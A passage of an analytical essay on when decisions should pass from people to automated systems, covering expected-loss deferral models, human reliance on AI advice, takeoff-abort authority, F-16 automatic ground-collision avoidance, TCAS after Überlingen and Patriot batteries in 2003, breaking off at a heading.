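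In their model, cases arrive at random and the machine gives each one a risk score. From time to time the machine moves into a degraded state, in which the same score means a higher expected loss. The experts never make mistakes, and whoever sets the policy always knows the length of the queue and the state of the machine. The best policy under these assumptions is to refer a case when

expected loss from automating it ≥ expert's fee + shadow price of capacity

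The *shadow price* is the future cost of making the queue one case longer. In the paper's simulation, the expected loss is 50 times the square of the risk score in normal conditions and 100 times in the degraded state, and the expert's fee is 2. If the shadow price is 3, the machine should refer cases with risk scores above 0.32 in normal conditions and above 0.22 when degraded. If a longer queue raises the shadow price to 10, the cut-offs become 0.49 and 0.35. The same case might therefore go to an expert when the queue is short and to the machine when it is long.

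A longer queue always raises the cut-off for referral, but drift does not always lower it. Drift makes automation riskier, which is a reason to refer more cases, but it also means many more referrals are coming, which is a reason to save the experts for the worst ones. Wang and Rachev get the intuitive result, that drift lowers the cut-off, by assuming that the added risk outweighs the need to save expert time.

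Their most useful result concerns staffing. Suppose a safety standard forbids the machine to decide cases above some level of risk, and such cases arrive at an average of eight a minute. If the experts can handle only six a minute, the queue grows without limit, and no choice of threshold can fix this. The organisation has to hire more experts, turn cases away or break its own standard.

The evidence is one simulation of content moderation, in which ten cases arrive each minute and five experts can each handle 1.2. A policy with a fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.37. Accounting for the queue reduced this to 27.00. Accounting for drift as well reduced it only slightly further, to 26.05, but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.65 to 2.54 per cent.

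The fixed policy was a weak baseline, though. Its average queue was 0.22 cases, so the experts had almost nothing to do while the machine made expensive mistakes. On the simulation's stated inputs, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost roughly 23 a minute (12.5 for automated errors, 8.4 for experts' fees and 2.2 for waiting), which is less than the supposedly optimal policy cost. The referral rule follows from the model's assumptions, but the size of the reported saving is poor evidence for using it.

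### From failure to harm

The other 2026 model asks how often a machine's failure gets as far as doing damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

Oversight enters the model through the middle factor. Under the model's assumptions, a failure does harm if and only if the system carries out the faulty output. The middle factor therefore equals the chance that a faulty output gets past every check and stop button. An organisation could measure this chance. The best level of automation is the one at which a little more automation would add as much expected harm as it saves in running costs. This level is lower when failures are more common or more severe.

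This is close to the reversibility formula, since fast detection and an easy override reduce the middle factor. Unlike that formula, the model treats harm as all or nothing, so a wrong payment that the bank recovers the next day counts in full unless the analyst adjusts its severity.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails in 3 per cent of them, and a failure that does harm costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85 per cent of failures do harm, so the expected loss is $1,275 per application. Srivastava and Sah assume that having people check the larger loans cuts that share to 15 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to $225. This saves $1.05 million a month, and the checks cost $100,000.

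Almost all of this saving depends on the assumption that people catch 85 per cent of failures. If the lender's staff catch only 25 per cent, as participants did in the worst case Manzey and colleagues describe, the saving shrinks to $150,000 a month. Below about 22 per cent, the checks cost more than they save. Loan officers may do better than those participants, but the lender should measure their catch rate before relying on the calculation.

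The paper's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Srivastava and Sah estimate that the firm could have lost $500 million and that the chance of harm after a failure was 0.9, then work backwards from the actual loss to a failure probability of 0.98. One disaster can't establish that probability, and changing either estimate would change it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the model still needs empirical testing, and suggest a study of more than 500 incidents.

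They also acknowledge that the factors may not be independent. The model assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, but Knight may have tested its software less because it was confident in its automation. The product would still describe the loss, but a designer could no longer change one factor and assume that the others would stay the same.

### Experts who have seen the machine's answer

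Approval looked very good in the pump example because the person and the machine made independent errors. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when the person sees the machine's answer first. Suppose that, with false alarms at 20, the person copies the machine in some cases and judges the others independently. The expected loss then rises from 1.28 if the person never copies to 2.18 if the person always copies. Once the person copies in about four cases out of five, approval is no better than having the person do the job without the machine.

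People can also make mistakes when they think hard about the advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat the machine's advice as independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor reads a blood test and becomes fairly sure of a diagnosis. A machine that relied on the same test agrees, and the doctor becomes surer still, counting the same evidence twice.

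The effect of advice in their model depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, advice helps. If it is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes the person worse, because the person counts the shared information twice, and only a stronger machine makes up for this. If it is large, either the person alone or the machine alone is best, depending on how good the machine is. This is theory, but a study by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists do ignore this overlap and also give the AI too little weight relative to their own information. The study concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

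*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the others to people along with its prediction, though showing them the prediction had a negligible benefit.

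Expected value can still be used, but the formula for approval should not use a person's unaided error rate. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) takes a better approach, giving each combination of an expert and a source of advice its own expected loss and fees. An expert without advice is one of the options, so the system can withhold advice that does more harm than good. However, someone has to test every combination.

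### Costs that nobody can price

Calculating expected loss requires measuring all harms on one scale. Srivastava and Sah note that comparing systems in different fields would mean putting lost money, harm to patients and hours of power failure into common units. Within one system the problem is smaller, because only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters. In the pump example, the machine is better if a miss is more than about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. People who would never agree on a price for a death may still agree that it is far more than 62 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. When the ratio is close to the threshold, the calculation can't show which option is better, but their expected losses are nearly equal.

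The result also depends on whose costs go into the formula. A firm that pays for false alarms while its customers suffer from missed failures can apply the formula correctly to its own costs and still choose fewer alarms than the public would want.

Some methods don't require anyone to put a number on how bad each error is. The 2018 paper on abstaining classifiers limits how often the machine may decline to answer, then looks for the classifier that best separates the two kinds of case. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) automates as much as possible while meeting a quality standard set by human experts, who have to evaluate enough of the machine's answers to show that it meets the standard. Choosing the limit or the standard is still a value judgement, but a hospital may find it easier to agree on an acceptable error rate than on how bad each error is.

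### Rare catastrophes

For a very rare and very costly failure, the formula multiplies a tiny probability by a huge cost. If a disaster would cost a billion and its probability is between one in a million and one in ten thousand, the expected loss is between 1,000 and 100,000. No feasible number of trials will narrow that range much, so the result depends on the designer's guess at the probability.

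One alternative is *minimax*, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose nobody knows how often the pump fails, and false alarms cost 20. The worst case is a pump that is failing at every check, where the expected loss is 100 with the person and 20 with the machine, so the machine is the minimax choice. The person was the better choice under the expected-value test because failures were rare. Minimax doesn't require a failure rate, but the choice here is based on an unrealistic case, because nobody would keep running a pump that failed at every check.

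A *floor* is usually more sensible. It requires a minimum level of performance in a particular bad situation, however unlikely that situation is. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares a floor with minimising expected loss in a model of an organisation whose staff find errors with the help of an automated checker. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and the staff lose skill without practice. The organisation pays for all the harm caused by the errors it misses, so it gains nothing by being careless.

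| Simulated result | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails, after a long period of working | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the best checker, practice costs more than it saves, so the organisation stops it. This lowers the expected cost but leaves the staff nearly helpless when the checker fails. The numbers come from the model, not from real workplaces. Gan and Gan do cite an observational study of colonoscopy. The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI assistance was introduced, although changes in patients or effort could also explain the drop.

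Requiring staff to always be able to detect at least half of errors without the checker would add about 15 per cent to costs at the organisation with the best checker. It would add nothing at the organisation with the weakest checker, where staff already meet the requirement. An organisation can also accept more false alarms while the checker is down. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lifts initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without extra training. If the work can wait, stopping it until the checker is working again may be better still.

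## Aborting a takeoff after an engine failure

If an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilot has no time to get a second opinion and must either brake on the remaining runway or take off with the remaining power. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Below V1, the pilot should abort, because there is still room to stop. From V1 onwards, the pilot should continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing, because an aircraft braking that late may run off the end of the runway.

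The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time, as Inagaki describes, they have to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure, and the alert may be false. Pilots must interpret even a correct "Engine failure" message, because they should stop before V1 but continue after it. Inagaki noted in 2000 that wrongly aborted takeoffs were causing overruns every year.

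### Inagaki's model

Between 1997 and 2000, Inagaki developed a probability model of who should decide whether to abort the takeoff. Like the test for the pump alarm, it compares the expected loss if a person decides with the expected loss if a machine does. But here the chance of acting in time and the loss from acting late change from one second to the next.

The model starts when an alert sounds. The pilot may judge it to be true, judge it to be false, or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates then either trusts the alert and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, lists three possible losses:

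- wrongly continuing, which leads to an emergency landing after the crew has dumped fuel;
- aborting unnecessarily;
- starting to brake after V1 and overrunning the runway.

The party with the lower expected loss depends on when the alert sounds.

| When the alert sounds | Who should have authority |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot, even though the pilot may be slow or mistaken |
| Near V1, but early enough for a pilot who doesn't hesitate to start stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
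| So close to V1 that only the machine can start stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too close to V1 even for the machine to start stopping in time | The machine, if the pilot may hesitate |

Neither the pilot nor the machine should always have authority over the decision to abort. If the machine always decided, it would abort at low speed for false alerts that a pilot would have had time to recognise, while a pilot with permanent authority would sometimes brake too late.

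The case for automating the decision is strongest at the last moment, when it is too late to stop. The aircraft should then continue whether the alert is true or false, so it doesn't matter that the machine can't distinguish the two.

In the model, a hesitating pilot also does at least as well at every stage by distrusting the alert as by trusting it. This result is less convincing because it may depend on how the list of losses treats wrongly continuing. The list assumes that the aircraft gets airborne and then makes an emergency landing, but an aircraft that loses an engine far below V1 may run out of runway first.

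### Where authority should change hands

In the two middle rows of the table, the answer depends on how quickly pilots respond and how often the alert is false. An example with invented numbers shows how.

If pilots' response times to an alert are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about 98 per cent of pilots will respond within 3 seconds. Halving the time window to 1.5 seconds reduces that share to about 16 per cent.

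Now compare these pilots with a machine that aborts at every alert and needs 0.2 seconds to do it. An unnecessary abort costs 1. A late response to a real failure costs 10 on average, since some late pilots will overrun and others will take off and have to make an emergency landing. Pilots recognise every false alert. If q is the share of alerts that are false, the expected losses per alert are:

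machine: q × 1

pilot: (1 − q) × P(pilot is too late) × 10

If one alert in five is false, the results are as follows.

| Time left before V1 | Chance that the pilot is too late | Pilot's expected loss | Machine's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 seconds | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 seconds | 2.3% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 seconds | 15.9% | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 seconds | 84.1% | 6.73 | 0.20 |

Authority should pass to the machine 2.98 seconds before V1. For an aircraft that gains 4 knots a second and has a V1 of 140 knots, this happens at about 128 knots. In the last 0.2 seconds before V1, the machine can no longer abort in time, so it should continue the takeoff.

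The less reliable the alert, the later authority should pass to the machine. If half of alerts are false, it should pass 2.64 seconds before V1, and if nine in ten are false, 1.36 seconds before. If more than about 91 per cent are false, the machine should never abort on its own authority. Even a good sensor can produce that high a share of false alerts, because engine failures are rare.

The handover point is less sensitive to the loss assigned to a late response. With one alert in five false, raising that loss from 10 to 100 moves the handover only from 2.98 to 3.40 seconds before V1. Hesitation has a larger effect. If one pilot in twenty freezes for several seconds, the chance of a late response with 3 seconds left rises from 2.3 to 7.2 per cent. The pilot's expected loss is then 0.57, nearly three times the machine's.

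The example also assumes that pilots can always tell a false alert from a real one, which is their only advantage over the machine. If they recognised no false alerts, they would abort as often as the machine but sometimes too late, so there would be no reason to give them authority at any speed. An airline or manufacturer considering such a system would need to measure this ability and pilots' response times in a simulator.

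### How authority passes between person and machine

Inagaki calls this arrangement *trading* of control, in which one party at a time is responsible for a function. It differs from *sharing*, in which both work on the function at once, as a driver and power steering do.

Passing control between a person and a machine requires a trigger. In the takeoff model, the trigger is an engine alert at a certain speed, which is fairly easy to define and detect. Other systems measure the operator's workload or performance and take over when workload becomes too high or performance too poor. This adapts better to differences between people, but the system may detect that someone is struggling only after their performance has dropped.

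The operator could also decide when to hand over to the automation. Inagaki cites experiments with conflicting results. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. In another, from 1994, letting the computer choose could be more beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. An engine failure is abrupt, and asking the pilot whether to hand over would add a decision when there is little time to make one.

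A veto has the same problem, since waiting for one would use up the time available. Inagaki and two colleagues therefore added a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the machine tells the person what it is going to do and then immediately does it. The person has no time to object, but is less likely to be surprised and to fight the controls.

### Whether a clearer display is enough

A less drastic change would leave the decision with the pilot but replace the "Engine failure" alert with "Go" or "Abort". In Inagaki's model, this removes the machine's advantage in the last moments before V1, because the pilot no longer has to interpret the alert.

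Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested the idea in 1999 in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. As Inagaki describes it, they varied the display, the timing of the alert, and who had authority. The person always decided in one mode, while in the other the computer could take over and continue the takeoff when it determined that the person could no longer start aborting before V1. The clearer display helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority, whereas none did when the computer could take over.

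It is unsurprising that nobody overran the runway with the computer in place, since it was there to prevent the late braking that causes overruns. It is more informative that people overran even when the display showed them what to do, which the model did not predict. Inagaki's accounts of the experiment give no accident counts, so they don't show how many accidents a clearer display would fail to prevent.

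The advice quickly goes out of date. If "Abort" appears one second before V1, about 98 per cent of the pilots in the example above will act on it after it has become wrong. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports a companion experiment in which "Go" and "Abort" again worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. It also argues that such short-lived messages could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and proposes a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

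### The principle of final human authority

Many aviation researchers think this decision should never be given to a machine. Charles Billings, who set out principles of *human-centred automation* for NASA, argued that people must be in command because they bear the final responsibility for the safety of a flight. They therefore need to take part in decisions and be able to monitor and predict what the automation does. Inagaki (2008), in *Improvement of Safety Through Automation*, gives a practical reason for this principle. When a fault is new to everyone, no procedure exists for it, and the pilots must use all their knowledge and skill to land the aircraft. A machine that blocks them from doing so could cause an accident.

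The takeoff model considers only engine failures, which is a serious objection to it. The elevator, the control surface that raises the nose, might also jam, so that the nose doesn't rise when the pilot pulls back after V1. Braking may then be the better choice, because running off the runway while slowing down is easier to survive than trying to fly an aircraft that can't climb. A machine that always enforced "continue after V1" would prevent the pilot from braking.

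Inagaki's first reply, in *「人間中心の自動化」は何を目指す？* ("What is human-centred automation aiming for?", 1998), is that final authority can be bad for the pilot. It looks like a privilege in normal flight, but in an emergency it can make the pilot answerable for an accident that nobody in the cockpit could have prevented.

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, also suggests that people can exercise their authority in advance, so that a machine may take a life-saving action without an order if the operator has already approved such actions for emergencies. His example is the automatic pull-up in some fighter jets, which already takes control from a pilot who doesn't respond. Advance approval suits events that designers can define and detect, such as an engine failure just before V1. It doesn't help with the jammed elevator, because a pilot can't give informed approval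 for a situation that nobody has thought of.

His third reply is that airliners already act without orders. On the Boeing 777, an engine failure during the takeoff run can turn the aircraft too sharply for the pilot to correct easily. When the thrust of the two engines differs by more than about 10 per cent, a system automatically moves the rudder to keep the aircraft on the runway. This is an exception to a strict rule that machines must wait for instructions, but it is weak support for automating the decision to stop or go, because the system leaves that decision to the pilot.

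Airline pilots still have the authority to abort or continue a takeoff, and the industry has mostly tried to prevent bad decisions without giving that authority to a machine. V1 removes most of the pilot's discretion. Aircraft systems may also delay an engine-fire bell so that it doesn't distract the crew during takeoff, for example until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1.

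Collision avoidance has developed in a similar way. In July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended although TCAS had told them to climb. The system coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so disobeying one is especially dangerous. According to Inagaki, pilots have generally been expected to follow TCAS instructions since a near miss over Japan in January 2001. They still fly the manoeuvre, but they have much less freedom to reject it than calling TCAS an adviser suggests.

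### When people accept a machine taking over

In later work on driving, *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compare a machine that warns a driver with one that acts. A warning prevents an accident only if the machine detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't responding, and the driver then obeys the warning. Automatic action requires only the first two. If the machine detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of inactive drivers, and 70 per cent of drivers obey a warning, then warnings prevent 66 per cent of accidents and automatic action prevents 94 per cent. But mistakes matter more when the machine acts, because a false warning is annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision.

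In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a machine that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The machine in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might be less accepting of a real machine.

If pilots react in the same way, they may accept a machine that aborts because they haven't responded, but resist one that stops them from braking after V1. Yet in the model, the case for the machine is strongest once it is too late to stop. Inagaki and Sheridan's solution for lane changes is a steering wheel that stiffens but still lets the driver override the machine by pushing harder. Throttles that resisted closing after V1 could similarly discourage a hesitant pilot from braking, while still letting a pilot with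 a jammed elevator force them shut. This design would probably prevent fewer overruns than a complete block, because a pilot who was certain but wrong could also force the throttles shut.

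## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Since 2014 the US Air Force has let a computer take the controls of some F-16 fighters when they are about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the jet clear and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers avoided much of the dispute over whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority by making the system wait until the pilot has almost no time left to act.

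The system is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, these crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be disoriented, too focused on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites research that put the total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and a diving jet can hit the ground well before that.

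A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Before Auto GCAS, engineers had fitted six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed, according to Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Pilots who could have responded often ignored the warnings or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

### How the system works

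Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the jet's position on the map. It then repeats a cycle that Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes roughly as follows:

1. scan the terrain ahead and reduce it to a profile of the highest point at each distance;
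2. predict the path the jet would follow in an automatic recovery, given its speed, weight and available thrust;
3. if that path is about to touch the profile, roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity (5 g);
4. return control once the jet is clear.

Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move closer together as the automatic recovery approaches, and a warning sounds before it begins. The pilot can override the system, switch it off, or pull up harder than it does. The first pilot it saved, in November 2014, had been firing at a ground target in a steep dive. He joined in the recovery, pulling 7 g, and levelled out much higher than he would have with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

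Earlier systems used height above the ground to decide when to warn. Height is a poor guide because a jet at 1,000 feet has ten seconds left if it is losing 100 feet a second, but only 1.25 seconds if it is losing 800. Auto GCAS instead uses *available reaction time*, which is how long the jet can continue before it is too late to recover. The F-22 programme adopted the recovery manoeuvres but triggered them at a preset altitude. This is simpler, but an altitude high enough for steep dives is needlessly high for shallow ones.

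### Why avoiding needless activations comes first

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
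3. **Prevent collisions.**

Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) state in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that preventing nuisances has a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, even though recovery is the system's purpose.

The system acts late mainly because pilots can switch it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) found that excessive nuisance warnings were the main limitation of the technology then in use. Suppose a system that acts early would prevent 99 per cent of crashes if left on, but annoys a third of pilots into switching it off. It will prevent about 66 per cent. A system that acts later and would prevent 90 per cent will do better if every pilot leaves it on.

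The ranking can't be absolute, since a system that never acted would satisfy the second requirement. It works because there is a short period when an alert pilot would already have pulled up but the computer can still save the jet.

Waiting until then also makes the computer's judgement more reliable, because a pilot's failure to pull up is weak evidence of trouble early in a dive but becomes strong evidence by the end. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground, and nearly all intend to pull up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one low dive out of 100,000. If the system acted three seconds before the last possible moment, when one healthy pilot in ten might still be diving, it would make 10,000 needless recoveries for every real rescue. If it waited until half a second before, when perhaps one healthy pilot in a million is still diving, it would make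 ten rescues for every needless recovery.

The engine alert in Inagaki's takeoff model lacks this advantage because a false alert just before V1 looks the same as one ten seconds earlier.

Waiting until the last moment leaves little room for error. If the computer misjudges that moment by a quarter of a second in a jet descending at 800 feet a second, the error amounts to 200 feet of altitude. The flight tests therefore measured the errors in the navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot separately.

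### How pilots set the threshold

To find out when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the time between the pilot's limit of comfort and the last possible recovery the *nuisance budget*.

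According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The designers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain, well short of the 1.55 seconds that the disoriented pilots cited in the 1951 report took to start moving the controls.

The test flights approached the ground in stages. Skoog's plan called for simulating every run. The first flights would have at least four seconds of available reaction time, and later ones would have three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The crew could stop at any stage if they became uncomfortable.

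Aviation Today (2018) describes 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash, but the comfort tests measured when pilots chose to pull up. Some could presumably have waited longer and still survived. The threshold also comes from test pilots who knew they were diving at a mountain, whereas a pilot in combat may accept a smaller margin. Setting the system to act at well under 1.5 seconds allows for some of this difference.

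Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was its lack of false alarms. Another reason was that it used the same recovery pilots learn in training. Interviews with test pilots are limited evidence about ordinary squadrons, but the result fits the history of the warning systems that pilots switched off.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them, or use the converging arrows to judge how low they can go. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. If they take more risks, past accidents will be a poor guide to how many lives the system saves.

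Auto GCAS is less prone to the out-of-the-loop problem than most automation because the pilot flies until the last second and so keeps practising the skill that the system backs up. The machine monitors the person, as Fitts and colleagues had recommended.

### The record since 2014

According to Shapiro, AFRL's development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2 per cent, but they were not fully independent because the tests reused the same aircraft and terrain.

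In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting the system to its Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s, which have digital flight computers. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground-impact accidents. Such accidents cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, so at that rate the system would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. But Lyons and colleagues describe 98 per cent as a design goal based on historical accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

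Published counts of the lives and aircraft saved differ. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives the highest in *Auto GCAS*. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier AFRL count, in which the latest confirmed save was in July 2020.

| Source | Date of count | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Today | September 2018 | 8 | 7 |
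| Wetsig, for AFRL | July 2020 or later | 11 | 10 |
| AFRL | Undated | 12 | 11 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 13 | 12 |

Shapiro reports an Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 pilots and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. Lockheed Martin says the system has already saved more than 10 pilots.

Deciding what counts as a save takes some investigation. When one student blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, his instructor saw the jet recover but learned only from the cockpit recording after the flight whether the student or the computer had done it. The late trigger makes these judgements easier, because a pilot who hasn't reacted with half a second left would almost certainly have crashed. However, the counts don't include crashes of F-16s that had the system, so they can't be used to calculate its success rate.

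Two F-16 pilots died when they flew into the ground or sea in November and December 2014, while the Air Force was still installing the collision-avoidance system. A pilot whom the system saved that winter wrote that earlier installation might have prevented both deaths. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers and needed new hardware before the system could be installed.

Shapiro writes that the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a misleading analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not show how often these accidents happened. Skoog counted five deaths and seven accidents that the system could have prevented between the start of the later development project and 2009. A decision about automation should include losses like these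 in the error cost of waiting for more evidence.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which Wetsig says account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. In October 2014, for example, two F-16s collided during training over Kansas. AFRL has developed a companion system that exchanges data between nearby jets and coordinates their manoeuvres to avoid each other. Combining the two systems is difficult because pulling up from the ground could send a jet into another aircraft. When Wetsig wrote, the combined system was ready except for a suitable encrypted data link.

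### Level 6 or level 7?

Parasuraman and colleagues place automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 7 of the ten-level scale. Inagaki places it at level 6, the veto level, because the computer warns the pilot first and doesn't intervene if the pilot pulls up hard.

Both classifications make sense. An alert pilot who sees the arrows converging can prevent the automatic recovery by pulling up, which works like a veto, but an unconscious pilot can't, so for that pilot the system is effectively at level 7. If the warning comes at almost the same time as the recovery, Inagaki's level 6.5 may fit better than either.

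The disagreement shows that a level number leaves out important details. A system that follows the rule "act unless the person objects" could wait half a second or half an hour. The success of Auto GCAS depends on the length of that wait and on whether the pilot is able to object during it.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, which advises airline pilots on how to avoid other aircraft, allows much more time. Inagaki gives 15 to 35 seconds between its instruction and the moment the two aircraft are closest. A pilot can therefore fly the manoeuvre, but it is safe only if both crews follow their coordinated instructions.

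On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend. Moments later, the jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb, while the TCAS in a Boeing 757 freighter told its crew to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction, and the two descending aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

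The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise. This gave TCAS priority over the controller without changing its level of automation. Pilots now need a safety reason to refuse its instructions. Version 7.1 of the software, which the Flight Safety Foundation dates to 2010, is also better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

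Airbus developed an autopilot function that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, first certified on the A380 in 2009. It removes the delay while a pilot reacts, and the risk that a startled pilot will pull too hard or too little. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The function might not have prevented the Überlingen collision, because a crew who believed the controller could have disconnected it.

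Manufacturers have been less willing to automate ground avoidance in airliners. In 2018 a Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today that the company had found no economic or safety benefit in it, and that pilots should remain in full control during pull-ups and traffic avoidance. A source at Airbus said the company had looked into such a system but was not actively pursuing it. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on Auto GCAS, thought the system would not be hard to adapt to an airliner, but the Airbus source disagreed.

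Boeing's position is easier to defend for airliners than it would be for fighters. Airline pilots don't black out in 8 g turns, there are normally two of them, and their warning system sounds 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. Still, a crew can misunderstand a warning or respond badly to it, as happened at Cali. An automatic pull-up that waited until both pilots had failed to act would take little control away from them, but its designers would have to show that it would almost never activate needlessly with passengers on board.

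## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS takes up a few seconds of a fighter pilot's time. An air-defence battery may also have only seconds to act, but its false alarms can kill people. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

### How a battery decides to fire

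A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. When the radar detects an object, the software follows its path, called a *track*, and labels the object based on its flight profile and other characteristics. The label might be "ballistic missile" or "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on radars. One characteristic is whether the object answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that replies with a code. If the transponder is broken, the aircraft won't reply, just as a missile wouldn't.

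A Patriot battery fires only with an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) puts the veto period at about 15 seconds. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a launch is reversible for a short time.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the mode suited Patriot badly because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against ballistic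 missiles that left too little time for a person to work through each engagement. The Army then came to rely on it while cutting the crews' training and experience.

### The Tornado

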